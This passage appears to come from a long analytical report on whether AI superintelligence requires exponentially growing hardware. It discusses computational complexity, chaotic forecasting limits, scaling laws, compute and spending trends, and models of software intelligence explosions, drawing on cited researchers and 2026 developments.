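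Developers have since evidently found ways to extend what models can do without anything like the growth in parameters that Zhan and colleagues projected. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-6 Astra, which can finish week-long tasks, but 10^18 parameters at 16 bits each would fill the memory of 25 million H100 chips, far more than a company could devote to one copy of a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 360,000 times fewer than 10^18.

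METR's usual horizons are based on finishing long tasks half the time. Reaching the Autonomous level is different because it requires long runs of failure to be very rare. Counting how many attempts a model needs to complete whole tasks, with written reasoning and automatic checks allowed, would test Zhan and colleagues' idea more directly than measuring how highly the model ranks the correct next word.

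## Search and unpredictability: costs that added memory does not remove

A learner can have enough memory to store the right rule and still be unable to use it in time. In the travelling salesman problem, the learner gets the distances between n cities and has to find the shortest round trip that visits each one. One rule that works is to try every order and keep the shortest trip. As with addition, the rule stays short however large n gets, but its running time limits how many cities the learner can handle.

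The number of different round trips through n cities is (n − 1)!/2, since neither the starting city nor the direction matters. Twenty cities have about 6 × 10^16 round trips, and a computer that checks a billion per second would need about two years. Forty cities have about 10^46, and the same computer would need about 3 × 10^29 years.

Storing intermediate results speeds up the search for the shortest route through n cities, but the work still grows exponentially. One method finds the shortest route through every small group of cities, stores the results and uses them to build routes through larger groups. It takes about n² × 2^n steps. At a billion steps per second, that is less than half a second for 20 cities and 20 days for 40. The method also has to store about n × 2^n results, or 44 trillion for 40 cities, and every extra city slightly more than doubles both the work and the storage.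 A computer a million times as fast, with enough memory, could handle only 58 cities in the same 20 days. The number of cities this method can handle therefore grows only logarithmically with compute, as the side length of a Hex board did with training compute.

### What worst-case hardness means

Problems in P can be solved efficiently, meaning in a number of steps that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently, even if they are hard to find. For example, the question of whether there is a route shorter than 1,000 kilometres is in NP, because a proposed route can be checked by adding up its distances.

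That question is also NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would give one for every problem in NP. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) lists Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles as other examples. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, meaning that P does not equal NP, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

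Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. 张 (2026) explains in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that efficient arithmetic circuits therefore cannot compute certain polynomials. A researcher at Oxford told *New Scientist* that P versus NP would still need new methods. Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far".

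Such a proof would concern only the worst case. It would show that every efficient method fails on some inputs, but not how common those inputs are or whether they arise in practice. It would also be about how running time grows with problem size, which can be a poor guide to running time at any particular size. Aaronson points out that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps counts as inefficient but would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10,000 steps.

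### The argument that hard problems prevent runaway intelligence

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially, partly because of computational complexity. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps and computers double in speed every year, the largest n they can handle in a given time increases by only one a year. Walsh noted that even exponential growth in performance is inadequate for methods whose number of steps grows faster than exponentially, and that no increase in speed would let a program solve every case of an undecidable problem.

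The writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument from chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet accurate simulation of molecules remains hard because the computation required rises steeply with their size. Naam suggested that designing minds could be just as difficult. If the difficulty grew as the square of the intelligence required, a system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself.

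Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the system could copy itself to get a successor at 100% of its level. This refutes the 70% figure, but each further improvement could still require more resources than the last.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that no physical computer could evaluate an AI's utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, because the interacting variables in a realistic environment produce far too many outcomes. Heylighen uses this to reject the scenario in which a superintelligent system single-mindedly pursues power as a means to some fixed goal. The argument applies to a planner that examines every possibility, but a planner could ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen grants that language models learn from human text what is relevant, and a dangerous system could narrow its search in the same way.

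### Typical cases, approximate answers and small advantages

Gwern's main reply to Walsh and Naam is that real tasks rarely require a perfect answer to the worst possible case. Researchers have found the shortest tour for travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible tour, equivalent to less than 500 extra metres on a 1,000-kilometre route.

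These programs rule out huge numbers of routes without examining them one by one. Natural and commercial problems often have structure that makes this possible. Naam cited protein folding as an exponentially hard problem, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins without solving the general problem.

Recognising such structure can also replace an impractically long search with an immediate answer. Suppose a program has to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. Aaronson explains that standard programs for logical puzzles take an exponential number of steps trying arrangements, whereas a person who counts the pigeons sees at once that none can work.

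Walsh acknowledged that much of AI consists of heuristics, or rules of thumb, for problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he expected that even a superhuman intelligence would be unable to find approximate answers to some classes of problems. For example, if the distances in the travelling salesman problem can be arbitrary numbers instead of distances on a map, no efficient method can guarantee a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest unless P equals NP.

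Encryption is a more practical example, because its designers try to make even typical cases hard. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but on an ordinary computer, the fastest known method for recovering them from their n-digit product takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps. Basu and Sabin reported in late November that no AI had publicly broken a widely used modern encryption algorithm. Gwern's reply is therefore strongest for problems that nobody designed to be difficult.

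People can sometimes avoid a hard problem by changing it. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always read its location. Gwern also suggests using more hardware. If the compute needed grows as n³, a million times the compute handles problems 100 times as large, but the exponential method above gained only 18 cities.

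Gwern's argument about small advantages does not require an AI to solve much larger problems. In 2016 the best chess program was rated about 3,358, compared with a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, possibly the strongest human player in history. The Elo formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If every game ended in a win or a loss, the program would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Neither player can search chess completely, but the program only has to search it better than Carlsen does.

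NP-complete problems seem to be at least as hard for people as for computers, as Aaronson emphasises, so worst-case hardness does not limit how far an AI could surpass humans. How much a small advantage helps depends on the task. It can decide a contest against a rival, but a chemist who has to simulate a molecule twice as large gains little from being slightly better than other chemists.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

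Mathematical research is a good test of both sides, because deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed proof quickly, but trying every string of n bits takes 2^n attempts. The logician Kurt Gödel raised this problem in a 1956 letter and observed that a fast enough method would let machines replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

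In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a proof-checking program confirmed the argument.

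OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the search worked. On 1 September the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that singularities never form and others that they can. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents working at the same time found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first launch.

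The agents produced about 130 billion tokens solving the problem. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates that the computation cost several million dollars. That is a lot of inference compute, but it is tiny compared with the space of possible proofs. Even if every token had been a complete attempt, 130 billion attempts would cover only the strings of up to 36 bits, less than five characters of ordinary text, so the agents' search must have been very well guided.

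Some of that guidance came from human mathematicians, who had done part of the search before the 88 hours began. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one with a singularity. The remaining problem was to do this while keeping the outside force smooth. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof also followed a method similar to one that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the method. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication.

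The result is still strong evidence against concluding that a particular famous problem is out of reach because problems of its kind are hard in general. In June, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, had described a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial problems AI was then solving and the Millennium Prize problems. AI crossed it within three months. The post also warned that for every AI proof there are hundreds of problems on which AI has made no progress. That claim is harder to test because companies seldom publish their failures. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI put the cost of solving each of ten long-standing problems at less than $2,000 but did not disclose how many other problems it had tried.

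The Millennium effort is better documented. The agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, so more than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that the total would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

These figures don't establish how the number of agent-hours needed for a proof grows with its difficulty. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours), and the Navier–Stokes proof took at most about 880,000, or 176 times as many. But nobody has a scale for measuring how many times harder one problem is than the other. The Navier–Stokes agents also started with the Euler solution and used a further-trained model for part of the time. Hex gave a usable curve because the same game can be played on larger boards. A comparable test in mathematics would need a family of theorems of adjustable difficulty and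 a record of every attempt, including the failures.

### How chaos limits forecasts

The agents could check a proof without measuring anything in the outside world. A weather forecaster has to start from measurements, and the weather is chaotic, so small errors in them grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is ε × e^(λt). The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some tolerance Δ, so the forecast horizon is

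T = ln(Δ/ε) / λ.

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, so λ is about 0.35 per day, and that the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 10°C.

| Initial error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 13.3 days |
| 0.01°C | 19.9 days |
| 0.001°C | 26.6 days |
| 0.0001°C | 33.2 days |

Each tenfold gain in precision adds 6.6 days to the forecast. A 60-day forecast would require an initial error of about 0.00000001°C, ten million times smaller than in the first row. The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in small features such as individual storms grow faster than errors in large ones.

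The 60-day forecast is so difficult because it needs very precise measurements, which are harder to obtain than to store. Storing each measurement ten million times more precisely takes only about 24 extra bits, and each of those bits adds two days to the horizon. With a fixed number of measurements, the horizon grows linearly with the memory used to store them. But if random errors average out across independent instruments, ten times the precision takes 100 times as many instruments, so the horizon grows only logarithmically with their number.

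*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) discusses a version of this argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Lawrence argued that uncertainty eventually overwhelms any forecast, that more computation doesn't help beyond that point, and that this places a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them.

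Sotala's main evidence comes from a contest in predicting political events. The best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. Under the formula above, tripling the horizon means cubing the ratio of tolerance to initial error. A forecaster with a ratio of 100 would need to raise it to a million, which takes an initial error 10,000 times smaller. Superforecasters, some of whom spent only a few hours a day on their predictions, cannot plausibly have known the state of the world that much better. Either the other participants were well short of the formula's limit, or political events don't follow the formula. The contest therefore supports Sotala's claim that there was room for improvement, but it doesn't measure how much remains.

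### Gathering data and controlling outcomes

Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that a system cannot keep improving its predictions just by rewriting itself. In Benthall's model, a system starts with prior beliefs, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, and updates them as data arrives. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware, but it has no intelligent way to choose better prior beliefs without evidence. Data is the only factor with no fixed limit, but the system has to get it from the outside world, and how difficult that is depends on its environment.

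Benthall concludes that concern about runaway AI is misplaced and should shift towards access to data, but acknowledges that the argument is not decisive. The limits on accuracy and speed matter only to a system already close to them. A system far from perfect inference could gain a great deal from data it already has. The Navier–Stokes agents, for example, could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but they needed no new observations of fluids.

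Sotala makes a similar point about learning. Learning software security or mathematics requires little contact with the outside world, and a system could test its predictions of human behaviour against the enormous record of online conversations. Physics would probably still need new experiments, which take time however fast the system is.

An agent that can act on a system may not need a long forecast of it. Suppose the agent can measure the temperature of a chemical reactor to within 0.1°C and correct it once a day, and that errors double every two days, as in the weather example. The error then grows by about 41% between corrections, so it stays below 0.15°C. The number of corrections grows linearly with the length of the task, so keeping the reactor stable for 60 days takes 60 measurements and corrections. Setting the temperature correctly on the first day and leaving it alone would require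 the ten-million-fold gain in precision.

Gwern quotes a maxim usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Such control requires enough power over the process and timely measurements. A shipping company can't steer a hurricane, but it can send its vessels around one or allow a week's slack in its deliveries. Sotala likewise expects a superhuman AI to react to events faster and better than its opponents, rather than rely on a master plan that covers every contingency.

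An opponent can make this harder by being deliberately unpredictable. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who give poker and warfare as examples of activities where the best moves reliably improve the chance of success but cannot guarantee it.

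## Whether superintelligence needs exponentially growing hardware

The case for reaching superintelligence without exponentially growing hardware can be written as a short argument:

1. The capacity of AI systems grows in equal steps.
2. The complexity they can handle grows exponentially with capacity.
3. Superintelligence corresponds to some finite level of that complexity.
4. Therefore, equal steps of capacity will reach superintelligence soon.

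The exponential claim affects only how soon superintelligence arrives, because anything that rises without limit eventually passes every finite level, even if it rises only logarithmically. Suppose a developer adds as much capacity each year as its first model had, and superintelligence means handling problems a thousand times larger than the first model could. If each year's increase doubles the problem size a model can handle, this takes ten years. If that size is proportional to capacity, it takes 999 years. If it grows as the 0.69 power of capacity, as in the addition experiment, it takes about 22,000 years.

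Linear growth in capacity is a much weaker assumption than the growth seen so far, since developers have multiplied their training compute every year. While they keep doing so, handled size can grow exponentially over time even if it follows only a power law in compute, so the argument doesn't need the claim that handled size grows exponentially with capacity. That claim matters if hardware growth slows, or for a developer who cannot buy more chips. A fixed stock of chips still provides linear growth in total training compute, because running them for two years gives twice as much as running them for one, but it does not provide more memory.

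### What a thousandfold larger problem costs

The relations measured or derived so far give very different prices for the same increase in problem size.

| What grows 1,000-fold | Extra capacity needed |
|---|---|
| Length of a sequence of rearrangements (the A5 task) | About 48 more layers |
| Steps in a task, with voting and independent errors of 1% | About 4 more votes per step |
| Number of stored facts | 1,000 times the parameters |
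| Length of a list of numbers to add | About 22,000 times the parameters |
| Steps in a task, if step errors fall as fast as excess loss | About 10^10 times the parameters and the data |
| Side length of a Hex board | About 10^7,598 times the training compute |

In the A5 fit, a network with 24 layers handles about 313 symbols. Extrapolating the fit to 72 layers gives about 313,000 symbols with only three times as many parameters. This is a long extrapolation, because the fit covers only 6 to 24 layers. The larger network would also need at least 3,000 times as many operations per problem, because a thousand times as many tokens would each pass through three times as many layers.

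The increase in parameters needed for addition is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the exponent corresponds to a model between 3,400 and 460,000 times as large. At the central estimate, the 70-billion-parameter model would have to grow to about 1.6 × 10^15 parameters. If its data grew in proportion, training would take about 500 million times as much compute, which is about 12 years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

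None of these tasks is a good stand-in for general ability. A5 is unusually favourable to depth because the whole problem is in the prompt, the rule never changes, and the combined effect of any number of moves has a short description. Much real work also requires the model to store facts. If a problem of size n needs 5 × log₂ n units of capacity for its steps and n units for its facts, a problem of size 1,000 needs about 50 units for the steps and 1,000 for the facts. As n grows, the facts soon take up nearly all the capacity, so the size of problem a model can handle grows only linearly with capacity, even if the model uses depth efficiently.

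The addition result may be too pessimistic because the models had to add the numbers themselves. An AI agent that can write and run a short program can add a list of any practical length without extra parameters.

### How far away superintelligence is

Even with a known growth curve, the time needed to reach superintelligence depends on where the threshold is set. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes some proposed thresholds. Loosemore and Goertzel ask for general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These targets are hard to compare, and neither specifies a problem size.

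The compute needed for superintelligence depends heavily on what level of intelligence the term refers to. Under the forum estimate, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 50 IQ points. Going from an IQ of 100 to 300 would therefore take 10,000 times the effective compute, while going from 100 to 1,000 would take 10^18 times, although both levels are far above any human.

Reaching a finite level on one measure may also not be enough for superintelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that a system with an infinite METR time horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. It would be perfectly reliable only on the kinds of task in the benchmark. Unlimited effective compute might likewise leave a system weak in fields where nobody has a clean way to score its answers. Since superintelligence has to cover nearly every field,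 the field where a system improves most slowly determines when it gets there. The level required in that field need not be very high, however, because people also perform poorly on problems that are hard for computers.

### Steady gains at exponential cost

*The Scaling Paradox*, an essay by Ord that Forethought published in January 2025, is pessimistic about how much added resources improve AI models. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. Under the 2020 scaling laws, the compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely call a method practical when its resource needs rise so steeply. Ord adds that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most other fields, people would expect more than a perceptible improvement from a 70-fold increase in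 resources.

Those powers depend heavily on how one defines accuracy. If accuracy is instead the reciprocal of the reducible loss in the Chinchilla formula, the parameters needed grow only as about the third power of accuracy and the compute as about the sixth. That is still steep growth, but much slower than the 20th power.

In *Three Observations*, Altman accepts the same unfavourable relation, that intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources, but draws a different conclusion. He claims that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Suppose each extra unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. If each unit also multiplied value by ten, value would keep pace with spending. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier keeps rising, so value would eventually exceed spending. Altman therefore sees no reason for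 exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

Altman gives no measurements of value, so this is a conjecture about demand. Ord considers something similar possible and thinks it partly explains the industry's enthusiasm, since a system that could replace half of all human labour might justify an enormous cost. Both arguments give developers a reason to pay for exponentially growing hardware, but neither offers a way to do without it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also argues that using more compute for training and inference is fundamentally what allows capabilities to advance.

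### The case for a quadrillion parameters

Some physicists think future AI may need far larger models. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss hardware for models with 10^15 or even 10^18 parameters, compared with about 10^12 today. They argue that human-level intelligence might take 10^15 parameters or more, because the human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and its neurons are much more complex than artificial ones. They also expect people to find uses for very large models once hardware can run them, as they did with larger computer memories. They don't claim to know whether future AI will need models this large.

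The brain's synapse count is weak evidence of how many parameters a model needs. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which is far more than a person remembers with 10^14 synapses. The number of parameters an ability requires evidently depends on the ability and on how the system learns it.

Storing 10^15 parameters would be feasible, since at 8 bits each they would fill the memory of about 12,500 Nvidia H100 chips. Training them would be much harder. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, an ordinary network of this size would need 2 × 10^16 tokens and about 1.2 × 10^32 operations, or 12 million times the training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A mixture of experts would need less compute.

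At 10^18 parameters, reading the model becomes a problem too. Wright and colleagues calculate that reading it once over a connection carrying a trillion bits per second would take about 90 days. They propose building the trained parameters into the hardware, for example as a pattern inside a block of glass that processes light passing through it. Such a device could run a finished model, but developers would still have to train it by other means.

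### How long hardware can keep growing

Spending on AI hardware is still rising exponentially. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. By its measure, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

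Growth at these rates cannot continue for long. Anthropic's spending is now close to $40 billion a year, and three more years of fourfold growth would bring it to about $2.6 trillion. Electricity is another constraint. Wright and colleagues cite estimates that AI already uses 44 gigawatts of data-centre power worldwide and will use more than 150 gigawatts by 2030, which implies growth of roughly 36% a year. For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year, most of the increase will have to come from more efficient chips, longer training runs or a larger share of that power for each run.

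Chip improvements also face limits. Thorstad notes that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more densely makes circuits harder to cool. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept its pace only by putting in far more labour and money.

### Gains on the same hardware

Hardware growth matters less if developers learn to do more with the chips they have. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Altman put the figure at tenfold in 2025. The rate varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. Prices also fall when chips become cheaper or sellers accept lower profits,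 so these estimates overstate the gains from better software.

Measuring progress by parameters avoids the problem of prices. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's test scores, then divided that number by the given model's actual parameter count. The highest ratio among open models doubled about every three months. On this measure, ability per parameter grows exponentially with time, though ability does not grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

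Training also takes less compute than it used to. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reviews several estimates. For image recognition, the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training stage, so Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every six months, or quadruples every year.

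If efficiency kept growing at that rate, a developer with a fixed number of chips would gain the effective compute for the thousandfold longer addition problem in about 14 years. Software efficiency would grow exponentially, so hardware would not need to. Ord objects in *The Scaling Paradox* that such gains reduce the compute needed for every level of ability by the same factor and leave the steepness of the curve unchanged. He is right about the curve, but if the compute needed falls to a quarter each year, a fixed number of chips can still become enough for a distant point on it. The argument from equal steps would then depend on whether efficiency can keep growing without more hardware.

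*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. The measure is loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, with lower loss meaning better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

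*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the earlier rate and just over five months at the later one. Scaling laws predict that the decline will slow if the training method is fixed and compute grows steadily, so something else must have changed.

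Loss can fall without a matching acceleration in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no break comparable to the one in loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

A model's ability can also improve while its pretraining loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. That 22-point gain is large, since the best score on the index rose by only about 14 points between March 2025 and March 2026. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in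 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to separate the two kinds of progress in models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed pretraining loss, their capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among such models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). So about half the recent progress of open models did not require better pretraining. It may still have required more compute, because reinforcement learning and long written answers both use a lot.

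### How far those gains depended on growing compute

Efficiency has improved while compute has grown, so it is hard to know whether it would keep improving if compute stopped growing. One explanation of OpenAI's sudden progress relies mostly on hardware. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research and unused computing power at once. Such a one-time catch-up fits the date of the break, but a lasting acceleration in research could produce the same loss figures.

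Some algorithmic improvements help little except at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer limited to the smaller scale would gain almost nothing from it. Davidson expects this to distort companies' estimates of progress only slightly, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. Companies have not published the data that would settle the matter, and Davidson asks them to do so.

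Small models also benefit from large ones, for example through distillation. A distilled model's parameter count leaves out the compute that went into its teacher. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, which distillation may help explain. These models show that known abilities soon fit on modest hardware, but a developer may still have needed more hardware to reach those abilities first.

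A longer historical comparison estimates how much machines and researchers each contribute. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the output of AI research as

A × K^0.2 × L^0.8,

where K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. They took the exponent 0.2 from economic data on research organisations, which pay about 80% of the value they add to staff. In this model, a thousand times the computing power with the same researchers gives only four times the output. But computing power doubled every two years, which by itself would double output every ten, and papers and patents did double about that often. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that growth in computing power was the dominant driver of progress in AI, although researchers were also crucial.

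Performance on machine-learning benchmarks doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that AI received a constant share of all computing power, but that share probably rose sharply. Nvidia's revenue went from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Faster growth in AI hardware may therefore explain part of the faster progress on benchmarks.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tie progress even more closely to compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, better algorithms come from spending on compute, so slower compute growth also slows software progress. The growth rate of task horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Using OpenAI's projected spending, they calculated that AI models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

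Under their rule, horizons grow far more slowly when compute is added in equal steps than when it grows exponentially. With horizons growing tenfold a year, the rule makes the horizon proportional to about the 1.4 power of training compute. A developer who added the first model's compute every year would have 11 times as much after ten years and a horizon about 29 times as long. A horizon of one week's work would grow to about 29 weeks' work. Continued exponential growth in hardware would multiply the horizon by 10 billion over the same ten years, if tasks that long made sense.

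The rule has not held exactly. METR originally found time horizons doubling about every seven months, but by late 2026 they were doubling in roughly half that time, while Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute stayed at fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning or AI systems' contributions to the research may explain the difference. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes the latter.

### AI systems that improve their own software

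If AI systems could do all the work of AI research, better software would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which could then improve the software further. Forethought calls the possible result, which would need no new hardware, a software intelligence explosion.

Ord's 2026 paper describes the usual model of this loop. Let A be software efficiency and C the fixed amount of compute, so the supply of AI research labour is C × A. Two effects limit what that labour achieves. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of research by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency also makes further progress harder and divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together these give

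dA/dt = k × A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β.

Efficiency grows exponentially when the returns parameter r is 1. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and when r is below 1, each takes more. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns parameter, r | Time for the second doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 10.1 years |
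| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |

Forethought compared software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which in its model means the loop would accelerate. But the researchers also had increasing compute for experiments during those years. If some of their progress came from that compute, the estimate of r for fixed hardware is too high. Forethought acknowledges that long training runs and limited compute for experiments would slow the loop, but expects more efficient training and experiments to compensate at least partly.

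An increase in A mainly gives a developer more AI labour of a similar kind, rather than more intelligent AI, so Ord calls the model an "efficiency explosion". The addition experiment allows a rough conversion between the two. If data grows with parameters, the length of the list a model can add rises as about the 0.35 power of training compute, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency would lengthen the list by a factor of only 11. Ord regards the efficiency model as a lower bound, though, because AI researchers could also look for methods that make systems more intelligent, and those might change the exponent.

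Ord's main result concerns the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. In the equation, improvement is continuous, but in practice each AI system has to design and train the next. With a fixed generation time, only finitely many improvements can happen by any date, so efficiency can become infinite in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. For example, infinitely many generations would fit into 4 years if they took 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is much more likely. Growth might then speed up for a while, settle into a fast exponential and finally level off near some limit of hardware, algorithms or data.

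Reaching a finite threshold for superintelligence doesn't require infinite growth, so Ord's result doesn't rule it out. If each generation took six months and raised efficiency by an average of 41%, 20 generations would multiply efficiency about a thousandfold in ten years.

Thorstad doubts that such gains could continue. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, and replacing researchers with AI systems would not change which discoveries remain. For example, the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The slowest stages of a process also limit its overall speed. If nine tenths of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster.

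The model of the loop already includes diminishing returns through β, so their existence alone doesn't refute it. The objection depends on whether β exceeds λ, which the history of other industries cannot establish for AI software. Bottlenecks are a more serious objection, because the model combines all research into one process with a constant r, whereas r could fall abruptly once the easily automated work is done.

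Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought at most linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale, since linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in playing strength. But the lack of an agreed scale is a problem for Thorstad's opponents too. The best circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and anyone who equates hardware with intelligence would have to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

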